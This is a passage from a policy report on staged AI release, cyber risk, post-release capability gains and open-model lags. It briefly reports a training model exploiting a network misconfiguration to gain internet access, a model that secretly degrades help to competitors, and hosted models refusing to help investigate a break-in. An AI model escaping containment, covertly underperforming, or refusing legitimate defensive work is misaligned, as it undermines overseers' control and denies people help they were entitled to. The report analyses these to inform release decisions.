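People also disagreed about how much danger there was to prepare for. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make cyber threats grow much faster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another open model, Kimi K3, did poorly in tests by American and British government institutes. It never ran code of its choosing on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. But GLM-5.3 scored far above Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, so this is only mildly reassuring about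 GLM-5.3.

### Stages before the public release

A developer can also stage access internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment. During internal deployment, staff use it while the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. External deployment adds protection against misuse by the public.

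OpenAI reviews a model each time before giving more people access to it. It required an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could use its Astra model, and it monitored Astra's full record of work, including its written reasoning. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. The company accepts that these will slow its releases.

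The internal stages matter for models that use tools because staff may connect a model to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. As access widens, more people can use the model and the model can reach more things. A review that considered only the number of users would miss the increase in what the model can reach.

Controls can fail even at the research stage. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of OpenAI's network to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes a stage easier to reverse, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

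### When delay gives defenders a head start

Whether a delay helps depends partly on whom it delays. Commey compares three groups in a mathematical model of release decisions. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal weights, copy a hosted model or use a foreign one. Ordinary defenders, such as small software projects, often have fewer alternatives. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no alternatives and depend on easy public access.

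Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate *r* per year. The chance that it has found one by time *t* is then

1 − exp(−*rt*)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would be expected to have a substitute. Immediate release gives the ability to the rest too. It therefore adds

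exp(−0.95) ≈ 39% of the ability's value for attackers

exp(−0.70) ≈ 50% of the ability's value for defenders

So restriction gives an advantage in access to whichever group finds substitutes faster, sophisticated attackers or defenders. If attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, immediate release would add 82% of the value for attackers and 22% for defenders.

These percentages are calculated as if the model were equally useful to both groups. At the baseline rates, attackers would gain more from immediate release if the model were at least 29% more useful to them. Opportunistic attackers also complicate the case for release, because it would give them 100% of the value if they had no substitute. Commey therefore does not conclude that faster attackers make release the better choice.

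A defender-first window, in which selected defenders have the model before the public, gives a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy protection at rate *m* and attackers find substitutes at rate *s*, the chance of a head start from a window of length *t* is

*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

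The first part is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. The table uses *s* = 0.95 and two illustrative deployment rates.

| Length of window | Defenders take six months on average (*m* = 2) | Defenders take three months on average (*m* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7% | 14% |
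| Nine weeks | 27% | 46% |
| Six months | 52% | 74% |
| One year | 64% | 80% |
| No end date | 68% | 81% |

Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks, and Z.ai's delay lasted two weeks. The percentages are not estimates of how those two cases turned out, because nobody has measured the rates and Anthropic kept some restrictions after its nine weeks. But the table shows why patching capacity matters so much. With a six-month window and defenders who take six months, doubling the window raises the chance from 52% to 64%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 74%.

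Commey similarly concludes that a developer should tie the end of a window to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not otherwise deploy the patches. A fixed date can arrive before anyone is better protected, although it is easier to announce.

The calculation makes strong assumptions: the developer keeps to its announced plan, the rates stay constant, each group finds substitutes independently, and each group either has an adequate substitute or doesn't. Independence seems especially doubtful, because one published model can give attackers and defenders a substitute on the same day. The window formula also follows a single typical deployment and leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the chosen partners.

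Commey also compares four complete policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few restrictions. The comparison accounts for benefits to users, opportunistic misuse and the drawback of being unable to recall a model. Under the baseline assumptions, a defender-first window of about 21 months does best, even though attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the search allowed windows of at most two years.

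No policy does best under all assumptions. In 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, controlled access did best in 32.3% of cases, compared with 7.7% in the narrowest range. A developer can use the calculation to identify the facts it needs, but it would have to measure them before it could base a release decision on the calculation.

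### Choosing the first users

Staged access gives the developer a lot of power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argues that Project Glasswing concentrated power and risk in Anthropic. It quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now held powerful ways to attack almost all well-known software. Thieves also had more reason to steal the model's weights.

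The developer's financial interests may also affect the choice. Commey notes that restricted access can protect a company's revenue whether or not it improves security, so a company may keep restrictions longer than is best for society. A software maintainer who is denied access may also be unable to tell whether the reason was risk, capacity or business.

Supporters can reply that giving defenders access first requires some selection. Anthropic chose its second group of partners on a reasonable basis, since for most of them an attack could affect enormous numbers of people. The company also planned to let more security professionals apply for access to do specific defensive work. Publishing the selection criteria and allowing appeals would help further. A government could choose instead, as happened with GPT-5.6, but it would then hold the same power to decide who gets access.

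Trusted users also need access that works in an emergency. After hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in, the company recommended that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own computers, while hosted models keep their safeguards. Commey suggests that a provider could instead approve identified responders for a particular case, keep secure logs and review how they used the model afterwards. This would let a developer keep its ordinary restrictions without blocking defenders during an attack.

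### What monitoring costs users

To learn from how a model is used, a developer has to see some of that use. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. With earlier models, paying customers could opt out of data retention, as some regulated industries need to do. The new rule could prevent those industries from using the models.

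Anthropic says it needs the data to detect new kinds of attack and to make its safeguards block fewer harmless requests. It promises to delete the data after 30 days and not to train on it. These limits reduce the loss of privacy, but they also restrict what the company can learn, since a patient attacker could spread a project over several months.

Some monitoring is hard for users to notice. iTnews reports that Fable 5 has a safeguard that secretly makes it less useful to people who appear to be building a competing frontier model. This protects Anthropic's business as well as limiting the spread of abilities. A developer that wants people to accept monitoring for safety would do better to keep the two purposes separate, or at least to disclose when it has acted on either.

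Open models avoid much of this problem. Hugging Face's investigation involved attack records and stolen credentials, which it kept from outside providers by running a model on its own computers. Access through a provider is the best arrangement for learning about misuse, but it can be a poor choice for a defender with sensitive data.

### After the weights are public, and when rivals won't wait

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do little more in stages, and licence terms are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* mentions reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited it.

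A developer can still stage a release before publishing the weights. It can move from internal use to vetted partners, then to wider hosted access, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. It can also publish smaller models first. *Beyond the Binary* recommends this kind of tiered approach. GLM-5.3 is an example, though its hosted stage was short, and a longer one would have given Z.ai a better chance of seeing unexpected uses.

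Staged release can't deal with tools built after the last stage. If a dangerous new tool appears, the developer of a hosted model can return to an earlier stage. A developer planning to release open weights has to estimate in advance how much later tools could add to the model's capabilities, and so needs the same safety buffer that supporters of worst-case planning use. The case for staged release therefore supports hosted access much more strongly than eventual open weights.

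Rivals may also refuse to wait. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies that put safety first could lose ground to those that don't. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

But a rival's coming release is also a reason to let defenders start early. If rivals' releases doubled the rate at which attackers found substitutes, from 0.95 to 1.9 a year, a six-month window with *m* = 2 would still give a 44% chance of a head start, down from 52%. The window would keep most of its value, provided that defenders were already working.

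Shared rules could reduce the pressure to rush. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for common safety standards that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models passed agreed levels of ability. OpenAI doesn't want companies to be at a competitive disadvantage because they take more precautions. It cites its own costly pause in training, which it began without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, so a careful developer can't yet count on others to wait.

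If a rival publishes comparable weights first, the developer should reconsider its own restrictions, as Commey recommends. Sophisticated attackers may be able to use the rival's model almost at once, while many defenders can't. Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips, far more than a small hospital could afford. Widening defenders' hosted access to the restricted model would then probably do more good than continuing to hold it back.

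## How much do tools added after release raise a model's abilities?

All three views depend on how much people can improve a model after its release. If later gains are small, or if developers can forecast them, tests before release can give a rough upper limit on the model's later abilities. If the gains are large and irregular, developers are mostly guessing how large a safety buffer they need.

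### Gains measured in training compute

It is hard to compare gains on different tests, because ten extra points on a maths exam may mean much more than ten on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*.
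2. Add the enhancement, such as a tool, and measure the score again.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide the two. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′* / *C*.

Toolformer, the early model with five fixed tools, had 6.7 billion weights, but it outscored OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute. GPT-3 still scored lower, so on those tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching the model to use them took only about 0.1% extra compute.

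*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a 20-fold increase takes a little over three years. So on a few tests, five simple tools improved results about as much as three years of growth in training compute would.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate, though they think the estimates are informative together. Most are lower bounds that depend on which larger model was available for comparison. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a larger model that had used only seven times as much compute.

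The gains also vary widely by task. When researchers fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific text and used its most common answer, the gain was more than 6 on two science tests and more than 2,000 on two maths tests. More training compute usually improves a model at many tasks, but a calculator helps only with those that involve arithmetic.

The measure is also less useful now than it was in 2023. Developers train their models to use tools before release, so a model without tools is no longer the natural starting point. The training compute of most frontier models is no longer public, according to Pimpale and colleagues. For many current tasks *C′* doesn't exist, because no amount of training would let a model reserve a cinema seat without some connection to the cinema. Recent experiments mostly compare the same model with and without the addition instead, and report the difference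 in percentage points.

### What skills add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SkillsBench* for skills, the folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. They collected 87 tasks in eight areas, including finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Nearly all the tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour, and a program checks the results. The skills had to contain general expertise, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a task's solution. They planned to run every task three times with skills and three times without, for each of 18 combinations of model and scaffold.

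Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 combinations improved, but by very different amounts. The models in this table all used the same scaffold, OpenHands:

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

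Claude Opus 4.8 was 13 points ahead of GLM 5.1 without skills but four points behind with them. A comparison made without skills can therefore rank models in the wrong order, which is a problem for anyone who judges a release by what it adds to existing models.

How much skills help also depends on the scaffold. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in Claude Code (43.0%) and OpenHands (42.1%). With skills, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code but only 53.1% in OpenHands. A developer that tested skills in one scaffold would not have learned how much they help in another.

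The average of 16.6 points probably overstates what skills add to an ordinary task, because Li and colleagues excluded tasks from the benchmark if skills made no measurable difference on them. This matters less for worst-case planning, since attackers can leave out any skill that doesn't help.

Agents were poor at writing skills for themselves. In three of the combinations, the researchers had the agent write its own skills before attempting the task, and pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. The agent sometimes failed to find the skills it had written, and some skills contained errors stated as fact.

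### When skills don't help

A smaller experiment found no reliable benefit from giving an agent more written guidance. In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 180 runs in which an agent attempted 15 computer-security challenges, making three attempts at each challenge with each of four amounts of guidance. The guidance ranged from about 600 tokens (fragments of words) to about 36,000. Every run used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same tools, supplied through MCP servers.

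The agent passed 35 of 45 attempts (77.8%) with the least guidance and 39 (86.7%) with the most. The difference is 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.8 to +24.6. The guidance may have had no effect, or it may have helped more than the average skill in SkillsBench.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because the interval includes both the SkillsBench average and the 18.9 points that skills added on its seven cybersecurity tasks. The agent in the smaller study already passed 77.8% of the time, so it couldn't gain more than 22.2 points. Guidance cut its failures from ten to six, or by 40%, while skills in SkillsBench removed about a quarter of failures on average. Four extra successes are far too few to show that the guidance was more effective, but they are also a weak basis for saying that skills don't work in security.

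Chacko and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that good tools can make guidance redundant. Their agent's tools returned precise, structured results, often within seconds, so it could learn from its mistakes. An agent filling in medical paperwork may get no such correction and would need to know the procedure beforehand. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers propose to test it on harder challenges by comparing precise tool output with raw output, each with and without skills.

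If they are right, combined enhancements have diminishing returns, as Davidson and colleagues suspected. A developer that measured a 10-point gain from better tools and a 10-point gain from skills could not expect 20 points from both. But every run in this experiment included the tools, so the experiment measured only what written guidance adds to an agent that already has them.

Adding more guidance can also make an agent less successful. On one challenge, the agent succeeded in none of three attempts with the least guidance, two of three with a focused guide and one of three with the full guidance. The full guidance included lessons from earlier work that steered the agent towards an unsuitable method.

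Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, looked more closely at when this happens. They collected successful and failed runs by an agent, turned five runs at a time into a skill, and varied how many of the five had succeeded. These are the results for two agents on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks done through a command line:

| Skill made from | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
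|---|---|---|
| No skill | 59% | 50% |
| Five successful runs | 75% | 79% |
| Three successes and two failures | 78% | 75% |
| Five failed runs | 52% | 48% |

The same pattern held for both agents on two other benchmarks. Skills made from five successes always beat having no skill, and skills made from five failures always did worse. The researchers made the skills from runs on matching tasks, so these gains may be larger than a general-purpose skill would give.

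This helps explain why agents do badly with skills they write in advance, when they have not yet seen a method succeed. It also fits what Jiang and colleagues found when they examined individual runs. In 65.7% of the cases with skills, the skills mainly kept the agent to a reliable procedure, such as a sound order of steps or a final check. In only 4.5% of cases did they mainly supply a missing fact.

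Finding the right skill becomes harder as collections grow. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the intended skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those the agent used. Task success stayed fairly stable, partly because related skills can help too. Li and colleagues counted about two million publicly shared skills, so a user's agent may face a much harder search than the ones in these experiments.

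The exact wording of a skill seems to matter much less than having one. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks in four styles, from general principles to detailed checklists. Over 1,800 runs, a skill in any style added 27 to 36 points for GPT-5.5 and 18 to 26 for DeepSeek V4-Flash, a smaller model. The differences between checklists and principles were small and uncertain, although with 30 tasks the study could have missed differences of several points.

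This is fairly encouraging for developers who test models before release, because they can see most of what a skill can add without finding the perfect wording. But they do need a method that works, and a new tool may have no successful runs to learn from. Tests with new tools will therefore tend to underestimate what people achieve with them a few months later.

### Scaffolds and running budgets

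Users can also improve a model's results by changing the scaffold or letting the model work for longer. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and it solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Such scaffolds often give the model more computing time and include instructions written for that test, so some of the improvement would not carry over to other work.

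An attacker might not need much money to improve an agent. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, started with an open-weight model with 32 billion weights and an existing scaffold. On security puzzles from a competition for high-school students, the agent solved 58% on a single attempt. The researchers then allowed themselves eight hours on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, and no help from people or stronger models. They tried five ways of using the time:

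- making more attempts
- allowing longer attempts
- revising the instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its own scaffold

Revising the instructions after each failure worked best, improving on the starting rate by more than 40%, which implies that the agent solved over 81% of the puzzles. But this figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so much of the gain came from having more chances. As with gpt-oss, repeated attempts are less practical against a live system, and the gains there were smaller. More attempts and longer ones also brought diminishing returns.

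The budget for a run is usually counted in tokens, and testers normally set a limit to control costs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the usual limits on five benchmarks for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let the models submit repeated answers, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. The average gains were extremely uneven:

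| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

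The usual limits on the two software benchmarks were already large, so the small gains there don't show that budgets are unimportant. *More compute, more capability*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores levelled off within the usual small limit. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it is based on only 12 problems.

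The effect is large in cybersecurity. AISI estimates the length of task, in human expert hours, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this time horizon rises from about two hours to about 14 when the token budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million. Lyptus Research found something similar using a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus gave it 10 million tokens instead of 2 million.

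Ordinary users can afford these budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. Prices also tend to fall, so people can get more out of a released model even if nobody builds a new tool for it.

However, a larger token budget is easier to test before release than a new tool. A developer can give its model 50 million tokens, or 500 million, and see whether its score is still rising. It can also allow many attempts and try the best scaffolds available. A developer that tests only with a small budget and a plain scaffold is mostly at fault if users' results later surprise it, but less so if the gain comes from a tool that didn't exist at release.

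### Can developers forecast the gains?

The effect of a larger token budget looks fairly predictable. AISI found that success on its security tasks rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. A tester who stopped at 8 million tokens would see a score of about 16% and could extrapolate to larger budgets.

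The line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%, and on HealthBench it was flat almost from the start. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a slope measured on last year's model may be too low for a newer one. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large runs from small ones but lists this as an open question.

Another approach is to forecast how well a model will use tools before it has learned to use them. In *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues looked for ordinary tests whose scores could give an early sign of this ability. They compared 42 tests across 34 existing models and found that reasoning and problem-solving scores were the best guide to tool use. Among the promising tests, they favoured those whose results reflected differences in training data more than chance. They then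 used a weighted average of the scores to rank six ways of training a model.

Six training methods form 15 pairs, and random guessing would rank about half of those pairs in the wrong order. The prediction method ranked zero to two pairs wrongly, depending on the size of the model and the test of tool use. Extrapolating from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the scale of its training, ranked 8 to 11 wrongly.

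Those best results came from the last checkpoint of the main training, just before the researchers fine-tuned the models to use tools. About two-thirds of the way through the main training, the method got three to five pairs wrong. The models were small, with 1.8 and 7 billion weights. The method could help a developer choose between training plans, but it predicts only which model will use tools better. It doesn't predict how much better, or what a model will do with a tool nobody has built yet.

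Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use released models instead of new training runs. The forecaster makes a table of many models' scores on many tests and calculates the single number per model that best summarises them. Pimpale and colleagues report that this number captures around 80% of the variation in scores. The forecaster then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a harder task from this number. This takes little compute, but someone has to run each new model on several tests before the forecaster can predict its score on the harder task.

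Pimpale and colleagues adapted the idea to forecast the best agents from release dates alone. They used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The forecast has two parts:

rating = *a* + *b* × release date

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c* + *d* × rating)))

The first equation assumes that the best models' ratings rise steadily over time. The second converts a rating into a score between 0% and 100%, along a curve that is steepest in the middle. A rise in rating that would lift a score of 50% to 62% would therefore lift a score of 90% to only 94%.

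When they tried this on past data for 38 models, the typical error was about 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. Those were mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, though, and not of agents. In February 2025 they made these forecasts for January 2026:

| Test | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
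| Cybench (security challenges) | 55% | 66% |

The difference between the columns is the forecast gain from better scaffolds, which is 33 points in software repair but only 11 in security. Pimpale and colleagues think the security gain is small because far fewer people had tried to build good scaffolds for Cybench. The forecast therefore partly reflects past effort, and the gain could be much larger if many people suddenly became interested in security agents.

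Later scores can test the left-hand column only if someone runs the same simple scaffold, with the same limits, on the models of January 2026. Newer results from other scaffolds, often with larger budgets, reflect changes in the scaffolds and budgets as well as progress in the models. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had not allowed for models making better use of running time.

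AISI's experience suggests the warning was justified, at least in security. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with the same testing budget of 2.5 million tokens, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

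AISI had said that its curve described past results and was not a prediction, so this isn't really a failed forecast. But anyone who had used the November trend to decide when defences had to be ready would have planned for far slower progress than occurred. The trend also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that it was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

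Before publishing weights, a developer needs to know how much a fixed model will gain as its tools improve. None of these methods forecasts exactly that. Pimpale and colleagues and AISI follow a series of new models, and Zhang and colleagues compare ways of training a single model. Existing evidence gives a rough idea of the gains from tools and methods that people already have, but almost none of it covers one model over several years.

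### Retesting the same models every year

A yearly retest could fill this gap. On the day of a release, the developer would record the model's best score on a fixed set of tasks and publish a forecast of how high that score might go over the next three years. Each year an outside team would test the same weights under three conditions:

1. the original tools, scaffold and budget
2. the newest tools, skills and scaffolds, with the original budget
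3. the newest tools, skills and scaffolds, with the largest budget that the same money now buys

Comparing the first two conditions would show how much new equipment adds, and comparing the last two would show the effect of falling prices. The first condition would also reveal whether the test had changed, for instance because a website used in a task had closed. Open-weight models would be easiest to study, since anyone can keep an exact copy. Developers of hosted models would have to preserve old versions and give the testers access.

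The testers would need to keep the tasks secret, because even if a model's weights are fixed, a new search tool could find the answers online or a new skill could contain them. They should also test several models, because skills helped some models in SkillsBench about six times as much as others.

The study would have to be much larger than the one by Chacko and colleagues, whose 45 runs per condition left an uncertainty of about 16 points either way. Reducing that to five points would take roughly ten times as many runs, or about 440 per condition, preferably on different tasks. At AISI's average of $10 a run, three conditions would cost about $13,000 per model each year. Finding and connecting the best new tools would probably cost far more, because it takes skilled people. The study should limit their time to what a serious attacker could pay for, or the result would mostly reflect how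 hard the testers had tried.

If the largest gains stayed within the published forecasts for several years, developers would have good reason to trust a safety buffer of that size. If even one model in ten far exceeded its forecast, the average gain would be a poor guide for decisions about releasing open weights. Microsoft's promised six-monthly re-evaluations would be much more informative if the company also published the results it had expected.

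## How fast do new abilities reach other developers and users?

Restricting a model keeps its abilities scarce only until somebody else offers similar ones. A three-year gap would give defenders a long head start and governments time to write rules, but after four months many organisations would still be working through their first patches. In most measurements from 2026, leading open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, though the figure depends heavily on the task and who measures it.

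### Cheaper training helps both followers and leaders

Abilities spread even when nobody leaks or copies a model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute this to the falling cost of training. Chips do more computing per dollar every year, and better algorithms need less computing for the same result. The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

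As costs fall, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Smaller developers therefore reach the leader's earlier level of performance, but by then the leader has reached a higher one.

Suppose a leading company spends $100 million on training a model, a smaller company spends $10 million and a university group spends $1 million. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computing per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image classification every nine months. Together, these would cut the cost of a given result each year by a factor of

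2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6

If the leader reaches a new ability today, the smaller company can afford it after 22 months and the university group after 43. But after 22 months, the leader's $100 million buys what would have cost $1 billion at the start. If budgets stay constant, the smaller company will always be 22 months behind. If the leader raises its budget to $200 million, the smaller company will need 28 months to match what that buys.

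Developers behind the leaders can catch up when further improvement stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost no room to improve. The same may be true of some dangerous abilities. For example, someone who wants to break into badly defended networks may gain little from a model that can also break into well-defended ones.

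### Learning from a rival's answers

The measured lags are much shorter than 22 months, and large budgets don't seem to be the reason. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's general index, 148 against 150. If the computing needed halved every nine months, it would have fallen by only about a third in that time.

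The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and algorithms for language models may improve faster than those for images. Followers also have a shortcut called distillation, in which they train a model on a stronger model's outputs without having to work out how the stronger model learned to produce them.

The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that three American security agencies said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from advanced American models this way. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report found that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction and that American firms help supply the training data. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute the claim.

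Distillation could also explain why some abilities spread faster than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little about exploiting flaws. A model trained on it could do well on general tests but badly on attacks, as Kimi K3 did.

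This is a plausible explanation for Kimi K3, but blocking answers evidently doesn't keep an ability scarce for long. GLM-5.3 appeared a month later and was far better at exploiting flaws. eWeek reports that Z.ai attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the approaches that work. A developer can check whether an exploit works by running it, so its model can improve without imitating a stronger model's answers.

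GLM-5.3 also shows a problem with rules based on training compute. It shares GLM-5.2's base model, so a regulator that looked only at the base model would have seen no change. Compute thresholds can also miss strong models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is well below that. Regulators could count later training too, but tools and scaffolds added after release may need no training.

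Pilz and colleagues still think that overseeing the developers who spend most on computing can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". This seems right for the first model with a new ability, but such oversight is much less helpful for later models that have the same ability.

### Britain's measurement in July 2026

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the fullest public comparison of this kind. It tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 narrow tasks that each require a particular security skill. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight are for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

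GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyber tasks even when new.

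UK AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper to run, at their developers' advertised prices:

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
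| | | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The prices per task cover only tasks that both models in the row solved every time. For the price of one network run with Opus, a user could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts could make up for a lower success rate if failures have no other downside, but they wouldn't help with a step that the model can never complete.

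UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled there, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked security skills or had trouble following a long plan. They also had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so they treat the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

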